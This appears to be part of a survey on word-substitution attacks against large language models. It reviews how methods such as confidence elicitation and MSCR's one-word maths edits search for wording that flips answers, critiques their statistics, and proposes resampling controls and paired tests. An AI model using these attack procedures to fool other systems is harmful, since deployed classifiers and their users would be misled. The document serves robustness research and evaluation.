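Formento and colleagues compared their attack with three label-only methods on 500 texts from each dataset. TextHoaxer and SSPAttack change many words until the answer is wrong, then improve the text while keeping the answer wrong. In Self-Fool Word Sub, described earlier, the model rewrites the text itself. The table gives each method's success rate and, for all but Self-Fool Word Sub, the average number of queries in a successful attack.

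| Model and data | Self-Fool Word Sub | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Confidence elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SST-2 | 2.2% | 8.4%, 171 | 9.7%, 83 | 19.7%, 26 |
| Llama-3-8B, AG-News | 0.3% | 19.4%, 100 | 26.7%, 153 | 30.7%, 42 |
| Llama-3-8B, StrategyQA | 1.7% | 24.7%, 52 | 29.7%, 20 | 45.7%, 11 |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 3.6% | 16.1%, 184 | 14.1%, 73 | 17.9%, 25 |
| Mistral-7B, AG-News | no result | 26.4%, 77 | 20.0%, 159 | 38.3%, 43 |
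| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 1.2% | 26.2%, 46 | 31.0%, 21 | 39.3%, 11 |

Confidence elicitation succeeds most often in every row. Its saving in queries is less certain, because these averages leave out failed attacks, and SSPAttack stops early when its first heavy round of changes doesn't work. Over all the SST-2 texts, SSPAttack used 11.1 queries per text on Llama-3-8B, against 21.8 for confidence elicitation. Dividing by the success rates gives nearly the same number of queries per success, about 114 for SSPAttack and 111 for confidence elicitation. On StrategyQA, confidence elicitation needs fewer, 19 against 27. Since it sends two prompts for each version of a text, it may send twice as many messages as the query counts show.

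The highest success rates, on StrategyQA, are also the hardest to interpret. Both models got only about 60% of these yes/no questions right before any attack. If a model can reliably answer a share s of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, so an accuracy of 60% means that it can reliably answer only 20%. Two thirds of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, which are easy to change. The elicited confidence is also a poor guide to which answers are right. For Llama, it separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 on SST-2.

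The attack succeeds more often when it has more candidate synonyms for each word, as it did against BERT. In a smaller test on Llama-3-8B, going from one synonym per word to 50 raised the success rate from 8% to 33% on SST-2 and from 13% to 62% on StrategyQA.

The attack succeeded less often against GPT-4o. The test used about 100 texts per dataset and up to 20 synonyms per word. Of the texts GPT-4o had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 14.6% for SST-2, 9.2% for AG-News and 29.7% for StrategyQA. A stronger version, which ranks the words first and tries up to 50 synonyms for each, succeeded on 28.4%, 14.8% and 36.8%. This version needed an average of 412 queries for each success on AG-News.

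Some of the successful attacks are valid. One model correctly answered that more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, but changed its answer when "related" became "connected". Other successes relied on substitutions that garbled the text or altered a name. "Injured Heskey to miss England friendly" became "Wound Heskey to senorita England friendly", and the computer system Unix System V became "Unix System volts". In another question, the War to End All Wars, a nickname for the First World War, became the "War to Conclude All Wars". Formento and colleagues call the candidate replacements vetted synonyms and measure quality with automatic scores, so the share of valid successes is unknown.

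New attacks that use only labels have also appeared since SSPAttack. *PivotAttack* (2026) first looks for the words that keep the label the same even when the other words change, then replaces those words. *LBA* (2026) uses sampling to find good synonym swaps within a low query limit. A new label-only test should include one of these attacks as a comparison.

All the results in the table come from runs with the temperature close to 0. When Formento and colleagues raised it to 0.7, the attack success rate against Mistral-7B on AG-News rose from 38.3% to 78.4%. The model and type of attack were the same, and the main difference was that the model's answers were now partly random.

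### One changed word in a maths problem

Chance matters even more for the results in *MSCR* (Sun, Dai and Ye, 2025), which are among the most alarming for large models. The attack changes one word in a maths problem, which the model then has to solve. Accuracy fell for all twelve open models tested, by 18.8 to 49.9 percentage points on GSM8K and by 12.6 to 35.4 points on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, fell from 94.39% to 75.59% on GSM8K.

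The candidates for each word come from three sources:

- the ten nearest entries in the target model's own embeddings, after filters that still allow small changes in spelling;
- up to five words from WordNet;
- any word to which a masked language model gives a probability above 0.1, of which there can be at most nine.

The attack goes through the problem word by word, trying one candidate from WordNet or the masked model at a time. Each candidate replaces every occurrence of the word. As soon as the model being tested answers incorrectly, the attack stops and counts as a preliminary success. A second language model then checks whether the answer is wrong.

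Many of the changes in the paper's appendix are not synonyms. "Josh" became "he", "than" became "Ethan", and "What is" became "What Is". In a problem about the divisors of 284, the only change was a lowercase "t" in the first word. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then listed the eleven divisors of 220 correctly but gave their sum as 220 instead of 284. In another example, the altered problem looks the same as the original in print.

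A small "t" may confuse a model that can solve such problems. Or the model may sometimes add up eleven numbers wrongly anyway, and one of those errors happened to occur during the attack.

### How many errors chance produces

*MSCR* sets the temperature at 0.6, so the model can give different answers to the same question. If it is right with probability p on every try, the chance of at least one wrong answer in n tries is

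1 − pⁿ.

A model that is right 99% of the time would therefore fail at least once in 50 tries on 39% of questions, even if the text were unaltered.

| Right on each try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 99% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 95% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

Fifty tries is a modest number for this attack, since the problem about Josh has 35 words and each can have up to 24 candidates. The drop in accuracy from 94.39% to 75.59% means the attack broke about 20% of the questions the DeepSeek model had answered correctly. If the model had a 99% chance of answering each of those questions correctly on every try, 22 tries would be enough to produce that drop by chance alone.

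This doesn't prove that chance produced it. The model gets some questions wrong more often than others, and the result depends a great deal on how the errors are spread. Suppose the model's average error rate is 1%, but all the errors fall on a tenth of the questions, which it gets wrong 10% of the time. After 50 tries, almost all of those questions will have failed at least once and none of the others will, so the total is about 10% of all questions, instead of the 39% expected if every question had a 1% error rate. Only an experiment can settle this, and the obvious one is a resampling control, in which the model is given the unaltered question as many times as it was given altered ones in the attack.

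*MSCR* doesn't report such a control or the number of queries needed to estimate one. Sun and colleagues ran each experiment three times and got similar results, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for the DeepSeek model's accuracy under attack. But averaging the runs can't remove this problem, because each run gives the model the same large number of chances to make a mistake.

The same doubt applies to their finding that attacked models write longer answers, 1.78 times as long for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K. The attack selects incorrect responses, and a model may write more when it makes an error, whatever caused the error.

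Hou and colleagues did run a resampling control, for an attack called MaSTer that rewrites whole maths problems. The language model Qwen2.5-32B rewrites the problem up to 15 times and, with a different prompt, checks that the meaning has stayed the same. The table shows how often the target gave at least one wrong answer to a question it had previously answered correctly.

| Target and data | Repeated asking | Attack |
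|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, GSM8K | 39.3% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, MATH-500 | 42.0% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 68.0% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 78.1% | 88.6% |

Asking again without the attack produced 64% to 88% as many failures as the attack did, so most of the failures under attack could have come from repetition. Hou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attack is the main cause. The attack does add failures, but far fewer than its reported rate suggests.

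The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, because the attack figures are identical to those from the main experiment, which used a temperature of 0, while the control used 0.6. At 0, repeated asking would have produced almost no failures. But that would not make the attack's failures meaningful, because at temperature 0 any edit, even capitalizing a letter, can change the model's reasoning. The proper control at that temperature is an equal number of harmless edits.

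Stopping early can bias a control too. Suppose that alterations have no effect, the model errs on 1% of tries, and the attack is allowed up to 50 tries per question. The attack then succeeds on 39% of questions. A control that copies the number of tries the attack used on each question fails on only 32%, because it gets very few tries on questions where the attack succeeded early by chance. The gap would look like an effect of the wording. The control therefore needs all 50 tries on every question, even those where the attack succeeded on its second try.

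Hou and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B each rewrite that had caused a wrong answer five more times. On GSM8K, it answered correctly 54.4% of the time, so it could often solve problems that had counted as failures. The 46% error rate is still high, and probably much higher than for the original problems. But the attack also selects the hardest problems, and the paper doesn't report how often the model solves the same problems unaltered.

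### What the second judge and the transfer test add

In *MSCR*, the judge is qwen3-max-preview, a commercial model from Alibaba. It reads the altered question and the target's response and decides whether the answer is wrong. If it does this well, it catches correct answers that the first comparison marked wrong by mistake, as well as cases in which the problem changed and the target correctly solved the new one.

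The judge can't rule out chance, since a random slip is also a wrong answer. It also doesn't have to decide whether the problem is still the same. In the original problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%. The house is now worth $200,000, so his profit is $70,000. The attack on gemma-3-27b-it, a model from Google, changed "by 150%" to "to 150%". On the natural reading, the house is now worth $120,000 and Josh has lost $10,000. The model instead took the new value to be 150% of the total cost and answered $65,000. The judge may be right that this answer is wrong, but the changed problem is different from the original and much less clear.

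Such changes are expected, because Sun and colleagues say that their sources supply "synonyms or antonyms". Replacing "Josh" with "he" is harmless in a problem about one man, but if Josh and Tom both buy houses, a reader can't tell whose profit to calculate.

Sun and colleagues also gave the altered problems made for gemma-3-27b-it to two commercial models. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, fell 15.88 points on GSM8K, from 97.41% to 81.53%, and GPT-4o fell 17.21 points. The objection about repeated tries doesn't apply to the o3 result, because nobody had selected the problems based on whether o3 got them wrong.

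The objection that the problems changed still applies, and the size of the loss strengthens it. Gemma lost 20.31 points. If the problems that the attack failed to break stayed in their original form, o3 failed on nearly four in five of those that had fooled the weaker Gemma. Hou and colleagues found much less transfer from weaker to stronger models. Of the rewritten problems that had fooled Llama-3-8B, 42% also fooled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, compared with only 18% of those that had fooled Llama-3.2-1B. In *MSCR*'s own results for MATH500, o3 lost 6.80 points, which is 40% of Gemma's 17.00-point loss.

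Gemma and o3 are very different models, so their shared failures are more likely to come from altered problems that no longer match the answer key than from random slips over capital letters. If many of Gemma's failures were such slips, o3 should have solved those problems easily. *MSCR* describes the second judge as part of the attack and doesn't mention using it on o3's answers. The loss is about 200 problems, which one person could check in a day or two.

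In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) leave the maths problem unchanged and add a short irrelevant text at the end. They found these texts with the help of DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model, and the texts also misled more advanced reasoning models. This isn't a substitution attack, but it is better suited to a transfer test because it keeps the original problem word for word.

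### A protocol for large models

The following steps add to the checking procedure for altered texts given earlier.

1. Fix the model version, the prompt, the temperature and the way of reading answers, and save every response. Have a person check a sample of the responses marked wrong.
2. Ask each original question ten times. Attack only questions that the model gets right at least nine times, so that lucky guesses don't count as knowledge. Include some questions written after the model's training data ended.
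3. Set a maximum number of tries per question before starting, and record how many the attack uses.
4. Run the resampling control with that maximum on every question, stopping at the first wrong answer as the attack does. At temperature 0, use harmless edits instead of exact repeats.
5. Check validity. For maths and factual questions, have a strong model solve the altered version without seeing the original or its answer. If the two answers differ, a person decides.
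6. Ask each surviving altered question and its original again, say 20 times each, and use only these new answers to estimate the effect.

Other models can help with the fifth step. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) looks for altered exam questions that one model gets wrong while reference models still get them right. If several good models still give the original answer, the question has probably kept its meaning. A person should read the questions that all the models get wrong instead of discarding them, because they may reveal a shared weakness.

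The sixth step matters because a search can mistake a model's random errors for effects of the substitution. If a model gets a question wrong once in 50 tries and the search happens to record that error, new answers will mostly be right and the apparent effect will disappear. The model will keep failing, however, if "connected" really confuses it about Genghis Khan.

#### Comparing the same questions

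The analysis should be paired, meaning that it compares each altered question with its own original. Let b be the number of questions that the model gets right in the original and wrong in the altered version, and c the number for which the reverse happens. If the alteration has no effect, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures the difference as

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and a z above about 2 is unlikely to be chance.

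Suppose a model answers 270 of 300 original questions correctly and 260 of the altered ones, with 12 answers changing from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The paired test gives z = (12 − 2)/√(12 + 2), or 2.7, which is fairly good evidence of an effect. Comparing the two accuracies, 90.0% and 86.7%, as if they came from different questions would give a z of 1.3, which is too weak to conclude anything. The paired test is more sensitive because it leaves out the questions that are easy or hard in both versions, which are most of them.

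The test requires new answers to both versions of every question, including those the model first got wrong. If the tester keeps only the questions the model first got right and counts those first answers, c must be zero and every random error counts as harm. With 20 answers to each version, the tester can calculate the difference in accuracy for each question and average the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of questions.

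#### Average and worst case

A drop in accuracy can be either an average or a worst-case change. The average change is the effect on someone who words a question once, in some reasonable way. To measure it, the tester picks one valid altered version of each question at random, before seeing any answers to it. The worst-case change is the effect an attacker can achieve by trying many versions and keeping the most harmful.

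Suppose a model answers ten valid versions of each of 100 questions and gets 20 of the 1,000 answers wrong, an average error rate of 2%. If the 20 errors fall on 20 different questions, an attacker who tries all ten versions succeeds on 20% of the questions. If they all fall on two questions, the attacker succeeds on only 2%. The average is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to work out the worst-case error rate, which is the share of questions where the attacker succeeds. The worst-case rate is in turn a poor guide to how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer.

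The losses in *MSCR*'s main experiment are worst-case figures, so they don't mean that changing a random word lowers the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 19 points. A worst-case figure should be reported with the maximum number of tries and the result of the resampling control, and it should count only valid altered questions that the model keeps getting wrong. One reasonable rule is to collect new answers to both versions of a question and count it as broken if the model's accuracy is at least 50 points lower on the altered version. With 20 new answers to each version, a model that is right 99% of the time would almost never show such a drop by chance, even if the attack had tried hundreds of versions.

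## Measuring how far large models resist

People often claim that large language models resist word substitution better than the classifiers of 2018 to 2020 did, and that resistance grows with size. If the second claim is right, a model with 200 billion parameters should hold up better than one with four billion.

Most evidence on how model size affects resistance comes from tests that reword each question without using the model's answers, so it reflects the average effect of new wording rather than the worst case that an attack measures.

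### One synonym rewrite for 23 models

Kostić and colleagues ran a large test of the average effect. Their 23 models range from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, and they used three benchmarks:

- MMLU, with 15,858 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects;
- SQuAD, from which they took 1,000 questions that a phrase in a Wikipedia passage answers;
- AMEGA, with 135 open questions about 20 clinical cases, where a language model marks each case out of 50 against medical guidelines.

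Llama-3.3-70B rewrote every item with synonyms. It was told to preserve the meaning and technical terms and, for SQuAD, to leave the answer phrase in the passage unchanged. For comparison, it also changed sentence structure while keeping the vocabulary, for instance by turning active sentences into passive ones. All target models ran at temperature 0.

| Benchmark | Mean loss, synonyms | Mean loss, sentence structure | Kendall's tau, synonyms |
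|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points | 0.98 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points | 0.93 |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points | 0.89 |

F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct phrase. Kendall's tau compares the ranking of the models before and after the rewrite, and is 1 if the order stays the same. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.98 means that only two or three pairs changed places. Synonyms lowered nearly every MMLU score but hardly changed the ranking. The order changed more on SQuAD, where GPT-4.1-Nano, for example, fell from 8th to 12th place.

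### Do larger models lose more?

On MMLU, Kostić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between a model's size (on a log scale) and the number of points it lost. They conclude that larger models are less robust on this benchmark.

MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Llama-3.2-1B lost only 0.9 points because its score on the original questions, 25.7%, was already close to chance. Dividing each loss by the original score makes the comparison between models a little fairer. Qwen3-4B lost 14.7% of its score and Qwen3-235B lost 11.0%, although they lost nearly the same number of points.

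A better correction also removes the effect of guessing. If a model can answer a share s of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/4, so its accuracy minus 25% is proportional to s. The last column shows how much of its accuracy above 25% each model lost.

| Family and sizes | Points lost | Share of the score above 25% lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4B, 30B, 235B) | 9.7, 8.4, 9.4 | 24%, 16%, 16% |
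| Llama 3 (3B, 8B, 70B) | 7.0, 8.1, 9.3 | 21%, 21%, 17% |
| Mistral (8B, 24B, Large) | 7.6, 9.3, 9.4 | 21%, 18%, 17% |
| GPT-OSS (20B, 120B) | 9.6, 9.7 | 17%, 16% |
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B, 27B) | 2.7, 5.7, 8.7, 9.5 | 20%, 18%, 19%, 18% |

The reported correlation of 0.84 comes from the 17 models whose sizes are public. It drops to 0.64 without the three models that have about a billion parameters or fewer. Among the other 14, the trend reverses for the share of performance lost, which has a correlation of −0.79 with size. Larger models kept modestly more of their original performance, but this advantage may level off, since Qwen3-235B did no better than Qwen3-30B.

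*Say It Another Way* (2025) shows the same problem with raw losses. It reports the MMLU accuracy of three Gemma 3 models before and after paraphrasing. The 1B and 4B models started at 23.9% and 32.3% and gained slightly, while the 12B model started at 56.7% and lost up to 2.3 points. Only the 12B model looks fragile, but it was also the only one that started far above chance.

### Did the rewritten questions keep their answers?

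Some of the loss on MMLU may come from questions that the rewrite spoiled. In the question about Maslow, Llama changed all four options. It turned "Hierarchy of needs" into "Ladder of necessities", which removes the term the question tests, and "Expectancy-value", the name of another theory, into "Anticipation-benefit". Llama had been instructed to preserve such terms, and Kostić and colleagues chose to print this example. They report no human check of meaning, so nobody knows how many questions have this fault.

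As a rough calculation, suppose that some fraction of the rewritten questions are spoiled, meaning they no longer have a recognisable answer, that every model guesses on those, and that the new wording has no other effect. Each model then loses that same fraction of its score above the 25% expected from guessing. The strongest models lost about 16%, so one spoiled question in six would explain their entire loss. Spoiled questions would also lower all the scores together and leave the ranking almost unchanged, as happened here.

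This doesn't show that one question in six was spoiled. Smaller models lost more than 16%, and a fault that affects all models equally can't explain the difference. The smaller models may be more sensitive to wording, or worse at working out what a "Ladder of necessities" is. If one in six is roughly right, a person who checked 200 rewritten questions could estimate the share that were spoiled to within about five percentage points.

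The other two benchmarks avoid part of this problem. SQuAD's answer phrases stayed intact, and neither SQuAD nor AMEGA offers options to guess from, so small models can lose points on them. Larger models tended to lose less on both, with correlations of −0.47 for SQuAD and −0.67 for AMEGA. On AMEGA, the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, lost 4.0 of its 15.7 points, while Qwen3-235B lost 0.3 of 37.3. Mistral Large, however, lost 2.4 of 34.9 despite its size.

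The SQuAD losses also depend on how answers are scored. They average 4.2 points for exact match, 3.4 for F1, and 1.8 for a metric that gives partial credit for paraphrased answers. Some answers counted as errors are therefore probably correct but worded slightly differently, though the most lenient metric may also give some credit to wrong answers.

### Paraphrases and consistency

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions but not the answer options, which rules out a change like the one to Maslow's hierarchy. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, and 34 models answered them. On MMLU, 28 of the models did worse on the paraphrases. The rankings again stayed nearly the same, with a tau above 0.9 on every benchmark. Lunardi and colleagues leave a manual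 check of the paraphrases to future work.

Lunardi and colleagues also measured consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer to all six versions of a question. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones also tended to be more consistent (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, and the researchers say they can't fully explain why the most consistent ones are so often wrong.

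Four of the weakest models have identical accuracy scores on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, which suggests that they always chose the same option number. A model that does this is perfectly consistent but right only about a quarter of the time, so consistency is evidence of robustness only if the model's accuracy is well above chance.

Models of around 100 billion parameters are still sensitive to wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares accuracy in English and Spanish on science questions, using several paraphrases of each answer option. With more paraphrases, the gap between the languages shrank from 4.4 to 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and from 4.0 to 2.7 for Nemotron 3 120B. Part of the apparent difference in knowledge between languages therefore came from how the options were worded.

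### Open-ended answers

Marking a long answer right or wrong misses changes in its quality. In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (2023), Wang, Ma and colleagues therefore used a reward model, which is trained to score answers by how much people would like them. They altered 10%, 20% or 33% of each of 1,000 open questions by substituting synonyms, swapping nearby words or misspelling words. The table shows how far the average score fell at the 33% level.

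| Model | Synonyms | Swapped words | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 2.5% | 3.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 2.6% | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 2.7% | 1.9% | 21.5% |

Synonyms did little harm, and a tenfold increase in size made no difference to it. Misspellings did about ten times as much.

However, these synonyms are poor. In Wang and colleagues' printed example, "what is the meaning of veronica in english?" becomes "what is the meaning that veronica in english?" at one level and "what is the meaning : veronica in english?" at another, although neither "that" nor a colon is a synonym of "of".

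The scoring is also doubtful, because the reward model scores the answer together with the altered question. When "of" was changed to "that" in one question, the target model still answered, almost exactly as before, that Veronica is a female name of Latin origin meaning "true image". But the score fell by a quarter, from 42.3 to 31.9, possibly because the question was garbled.

The study is best known for concluding that robustness tends to fall as developers fine-tune a model to follow instructions and please users. This conclusion also appears in the abstract of the journal version, *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). The 2023 figures for synonyms alone are mixed. Averaged over the three levels, the loss rose from 1.3% for the original Llama-7B to 3.6% for Beaver-7B, a fine-tuned descendant, but fell from 1.8% for Llama-2-7B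 to 1.6% for its chat version.

Results from other attacks are also inconclusive. *PromptRobust* (2023) reports that the chat version of Llama-2-7B withstood attacks better than the base model on two classification tasks.

### Model size under a real attack

Among the tests above, only the attacks in *PromptRobust* searched for words that would hurt a model's performance. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2024) also did this in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned models from three families on five classification tasks. Their attack uses access to a model's internals to calculate which direction of change in a word's vector would hurt the model most, then picks the similar word that moves furthest in that direction. The table gives the attack success rate for the smallest and largest model of each family. In the DBpedia task, models sort encyclopedia entries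 by topic.

| Family | Sizes | IMDb | SST-2 | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 60M, 11B | 85%, 66% | 73%, 77% | 60%, 11% |
| OPT | 125M, 13B | 23%, 15% | 16%, 19% | 28%, 20% |
| Llama | 7B, 13B | 14%, 13% | 15%, 16% | 23%, 27% |

(The 66% for the largest T5 is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives the same figures for an instruction-tuned version of that model and 48% for the plain one.)

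A model's family affects its resistance more than its size does. On IMDb, the smallest OPT model resisted attacks far better than a T5 model 88 times as large. Within a family, larger models were much more resistant on some tasks but no more resistant on others.

Yang and colleagues conclude that models like OPT and Llama, which only predict the next word, are more robust than T5, which has a separate part for reading the input. But this may be partly because the attack works less well on them. When the researchers gave the smallest OPT model an output layer with just two labels, the attack's success rate on IMDb rose from 23% to 32%. They explain that the attack can find a harmful direction more easily with such a layer.

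*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) finds a similar difference between families with an attack that isn't based on synonyms. On IMDb, the attack succeeded almost every time against a Pythia model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. Larger Pythia models consistently took more attack steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took similar numbers. So resistance grows with size in some families and tasks, but not as a general rule.

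### Large models against the older classifiers

Comparing older and newer language models properly requires running the same search, with the same candidate sets and limits, on both a fine-tuned BERT and a prompted large model. The closest published comparisons each lack part of this setup. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses TextFooler and BERT-Attack on three models, but the largest has only 250 million parameters.

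Mudryi and Ignatenko tested a much larger model, GPT-4o, on texts that had fooled three other classifiers, but didn't search for texts that fool GPT-4o itself. They fine-tuned the three classifiers on Ukrainian reviews, on news headlines, and on social media posts labelled as manipulative or not manipulative. They then attacked each classifier and gave GPT-4o a sample of 600 successful texts for each combination of attack and dataset. XLM-RoBERTa, in the middle column, was the most resistant of the three classifiers on average.

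| Attack and data | XLM-RoBERTa, attacked directly | GPT-4o, on texts that fooled a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, reviews | 77.9% to 49.7% | 44.0% to 29.0% |
| TextFooler, headlines | 93.5% to 83.0% | 61.8% to 61.0% |
| TextFooler, posts | 80.1% to 47.4% | 80.0% to 73.1% |
| BERT-Attack, reviews | 77.9% to 67.3% | 28.8% to 21.0% |
| BERT-Attack, headlines | 93.5% to 69.1% | 62.8% to 52.0% |
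| BERT-Attack, posts | 80.1% to 61.5% | 72.0% to 64.2% |

Every text in the last column had fooled the classifier it was written for. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by between 1% and 34% of its original value, so it clearly doesn't share most of the classifiers' errors. (The abstract gives the range of its losses as 6.9 to 15.0 points, which leaves out the loss of 0.83 points on headlines.)

This is weak evidence that GPT-4o is harder to attack, because substitution attacks often transfer poorly even between small models that are easy to fool with a direct search.

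Some of GPT-4o's changed answers may also be right. Mudryi and Ignatenko read 100 examples for each attack and dataset, and judged the replacement fluent and correct in 38% to 51% of cases for TextFooler and 36% to 42% for BERT-Attack. The reviews have five grades, so replacing "wonderful" with "good" could justify a lower one. GPT-4o's accuracy on reviews was low before the attacks, probably because about 71% of the reviews have the top grade. A fine-tuned classifier can learn this imbalance, but a model with a few examples in its prompt can't.

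Comparing published success rates doesn't work either, because the rates for BERT alone vary widely. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler brought nearly all its target models below 10% accuracy. Morris and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 5% to 14% of texts when substitutions had to pass stricter checks on meaning. Hauser and colleagues pushed the success rates of several attacks below 5% by processing the text before BERT classified it. The rate also depends on the attack. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), TextFooler succeeded in 66.7% of its attacks on one fine-tuned BERT classifier, while A2T, another substitution attack, succeeded in only 25.4%.

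The attack that uses a model's stated confidence succeeded on 9% to 37% of GPT-4o's correct answers, depending on the dataset and the version of the attack. Those rates make GPT-4o look much sturdier than BERT was under the original TextFooler, but more fragile than BERT was under the stricter version. These studies don't establish that large models resist better, though the claim is plausible.

These results also come from fairly old models. The newest of the 23 models that Kostić and colleagues tested date from 2025, and GPT-4o is from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

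### Why random rewording and a search disagree

A random rewording tests one version of a question, while a search succeeds if any version it tries makes the model fail. The same model can therefore look robust to random rewording but fragile under search.

The gap can be large in real models. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword benchmark problems in many ways, such as making them more polite or telling them from a farmer's point of view. A second model discarded the versions whose answer had changed, which left about 20 per problem. A model's worst-case accuracy is the share of problems it gets right in every version. Two of the study's eight target models were also among the 23 models in the synonym test, and each scored almost the same on the original MMLU questions in both studies.

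| Model, on MMLU | Original to one synonym rewrite | Original to worst case over about 20 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.4% to 71.8% | 81.2% to 23.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8% to 54.7% | 62.2% to 16.4% |

The rewordings in the last column are also more drastic than synonyms, but much of the gap comes from how the two measures work. With a single rewrite, questions the model newly gets right cancel out some of those it newly gets wrong. In a worst-case score nothing cancels, and each added version can lower the score but never raise it. Thakur and colleagues found that one random rewording revealed 30% of the problems on which a model's result could change, five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the number of versions is also reported.

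Only part of the drop comes from meaning-preserving changes in wording. Adding whitespace, which can't change what a problem means, turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones. If 20 harmless edits each had an independent 11.7% chance of breaking an answer, 92% of correct answers would fail at least once. Real failures cluster on certain problems, so the true figure would be lower, but this instability could still explain a good part of the drop.

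Some rewordings may also be faulty. The most damaging kind splits a problem into smaller questions. The printed example is about the thickness of four books. The part shown asks for thicknesses but gives no measurements, and the model Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. Phi-4 was right if the omitted part has no measurements either. Thakur and colleagues did not compare their model judges with human judges.

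They conclude that the best models depend most on wording, because a model's net loss (answers lost minus answers gained) rises almost in a straight line with its original accuracy, with a correlation of 0.98. But equally fragile models would produce such a line. If every model lost a fraction f of its correct answers and gained a fraction g of its wrong ones, a model with accuracy a would have a net loss of

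fa − g(1 − a) = (f + g)a − g,

which is a straight line in a. The share of correct answers lost is a fairer measure, and it points the other way. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B lost 60% of its correct answers in the worst case, while the much weaker Mistral-7B lost 94%. On MMLU they were nearly equal, at 71% and 74%.

A search tries many versions of a text and uses the model's responses to choose among them. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) isolates the effect of that choice by replacing tokens (words or pieces of words) at the same positions with either random tokens or tokens chosen by HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's internals. HotFlip did more harm to all six models, whether it changed 5% or 30% of the text. The replacements weren't synonyms, but the same should hold for any candidate set that contains both harmless and harmful words. So the modest advantage of larger models under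 random synonyms may not hold against an attacker who picks the synonyms.

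## Explaining why large models resist, and where they do not

Large models kept most of their accuracy when another model reworded their questions with synonyms, and the larger ones kept slightly more. There are four plausible explanations for such resistance, and each makes a prediction that someone could test:

- Pretraining has shown the model rare words in many contexts. If this is the reason, replacing common words with rare ones should do little harm, and models with more training text should cope better.
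- The model represents each word according to its context. Synonyms should then produce similar internal states, but only in the right sense, so "commend" could stand in for "recommend" and "urge" could not.
- Nobody has fitted a prompted model to one small dataset, so it hasn't learned that dataset's surface cues. The same model should be easier to fool after fine-tuning on such a dataset.
- A model that reasons step by step can work out an odd word from the rest of the text. Turning the reasoning on should then reduce the damage from the same altered texts.

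All four could be true at once, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Rare words and grammar

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) is the cleanest test of word rarity. It rebuilds all 67 grammar tests in BLiMP with nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands. Each test item is a pair of similar sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and a model gets the item right if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. One pair in the rarest band is "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" and "These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman".

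| | Original BLiMP | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median word, occurrences per million words | 18 | 11 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Word pairs absent from a large corpus | 9.3% | 17.7% | 71.3% | 86.3% |
| Average accuracy of seven base models | 79.7% | 77.5% | 76.9% | 76.0% |

(The word pairs are grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. The base models have had no training in following instructions, and the largest has 72 billion parameters.)

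Sentence probability fell steadily as the words got rarer, with the average probability per word dropping by a factor of about 13 from the most common words to the rarest. Yet the models lost only 0.6 to 2.6 points of accuracy between the common and very rare bands. Since guessing scores 50%, they lost about 6% of their average advantage over guessing.

A big drop in probability can reduce accuracy so little because both sentences in a pair contain equally rare words, so most of the drop cancels out when the model compares them. Something similar should happen when a prompted model classifies a review, because it compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after the same text, and strange wording doesn't by itself favour either answer. The study's best-supported result is that a lower probability need not mean a wrong answer.

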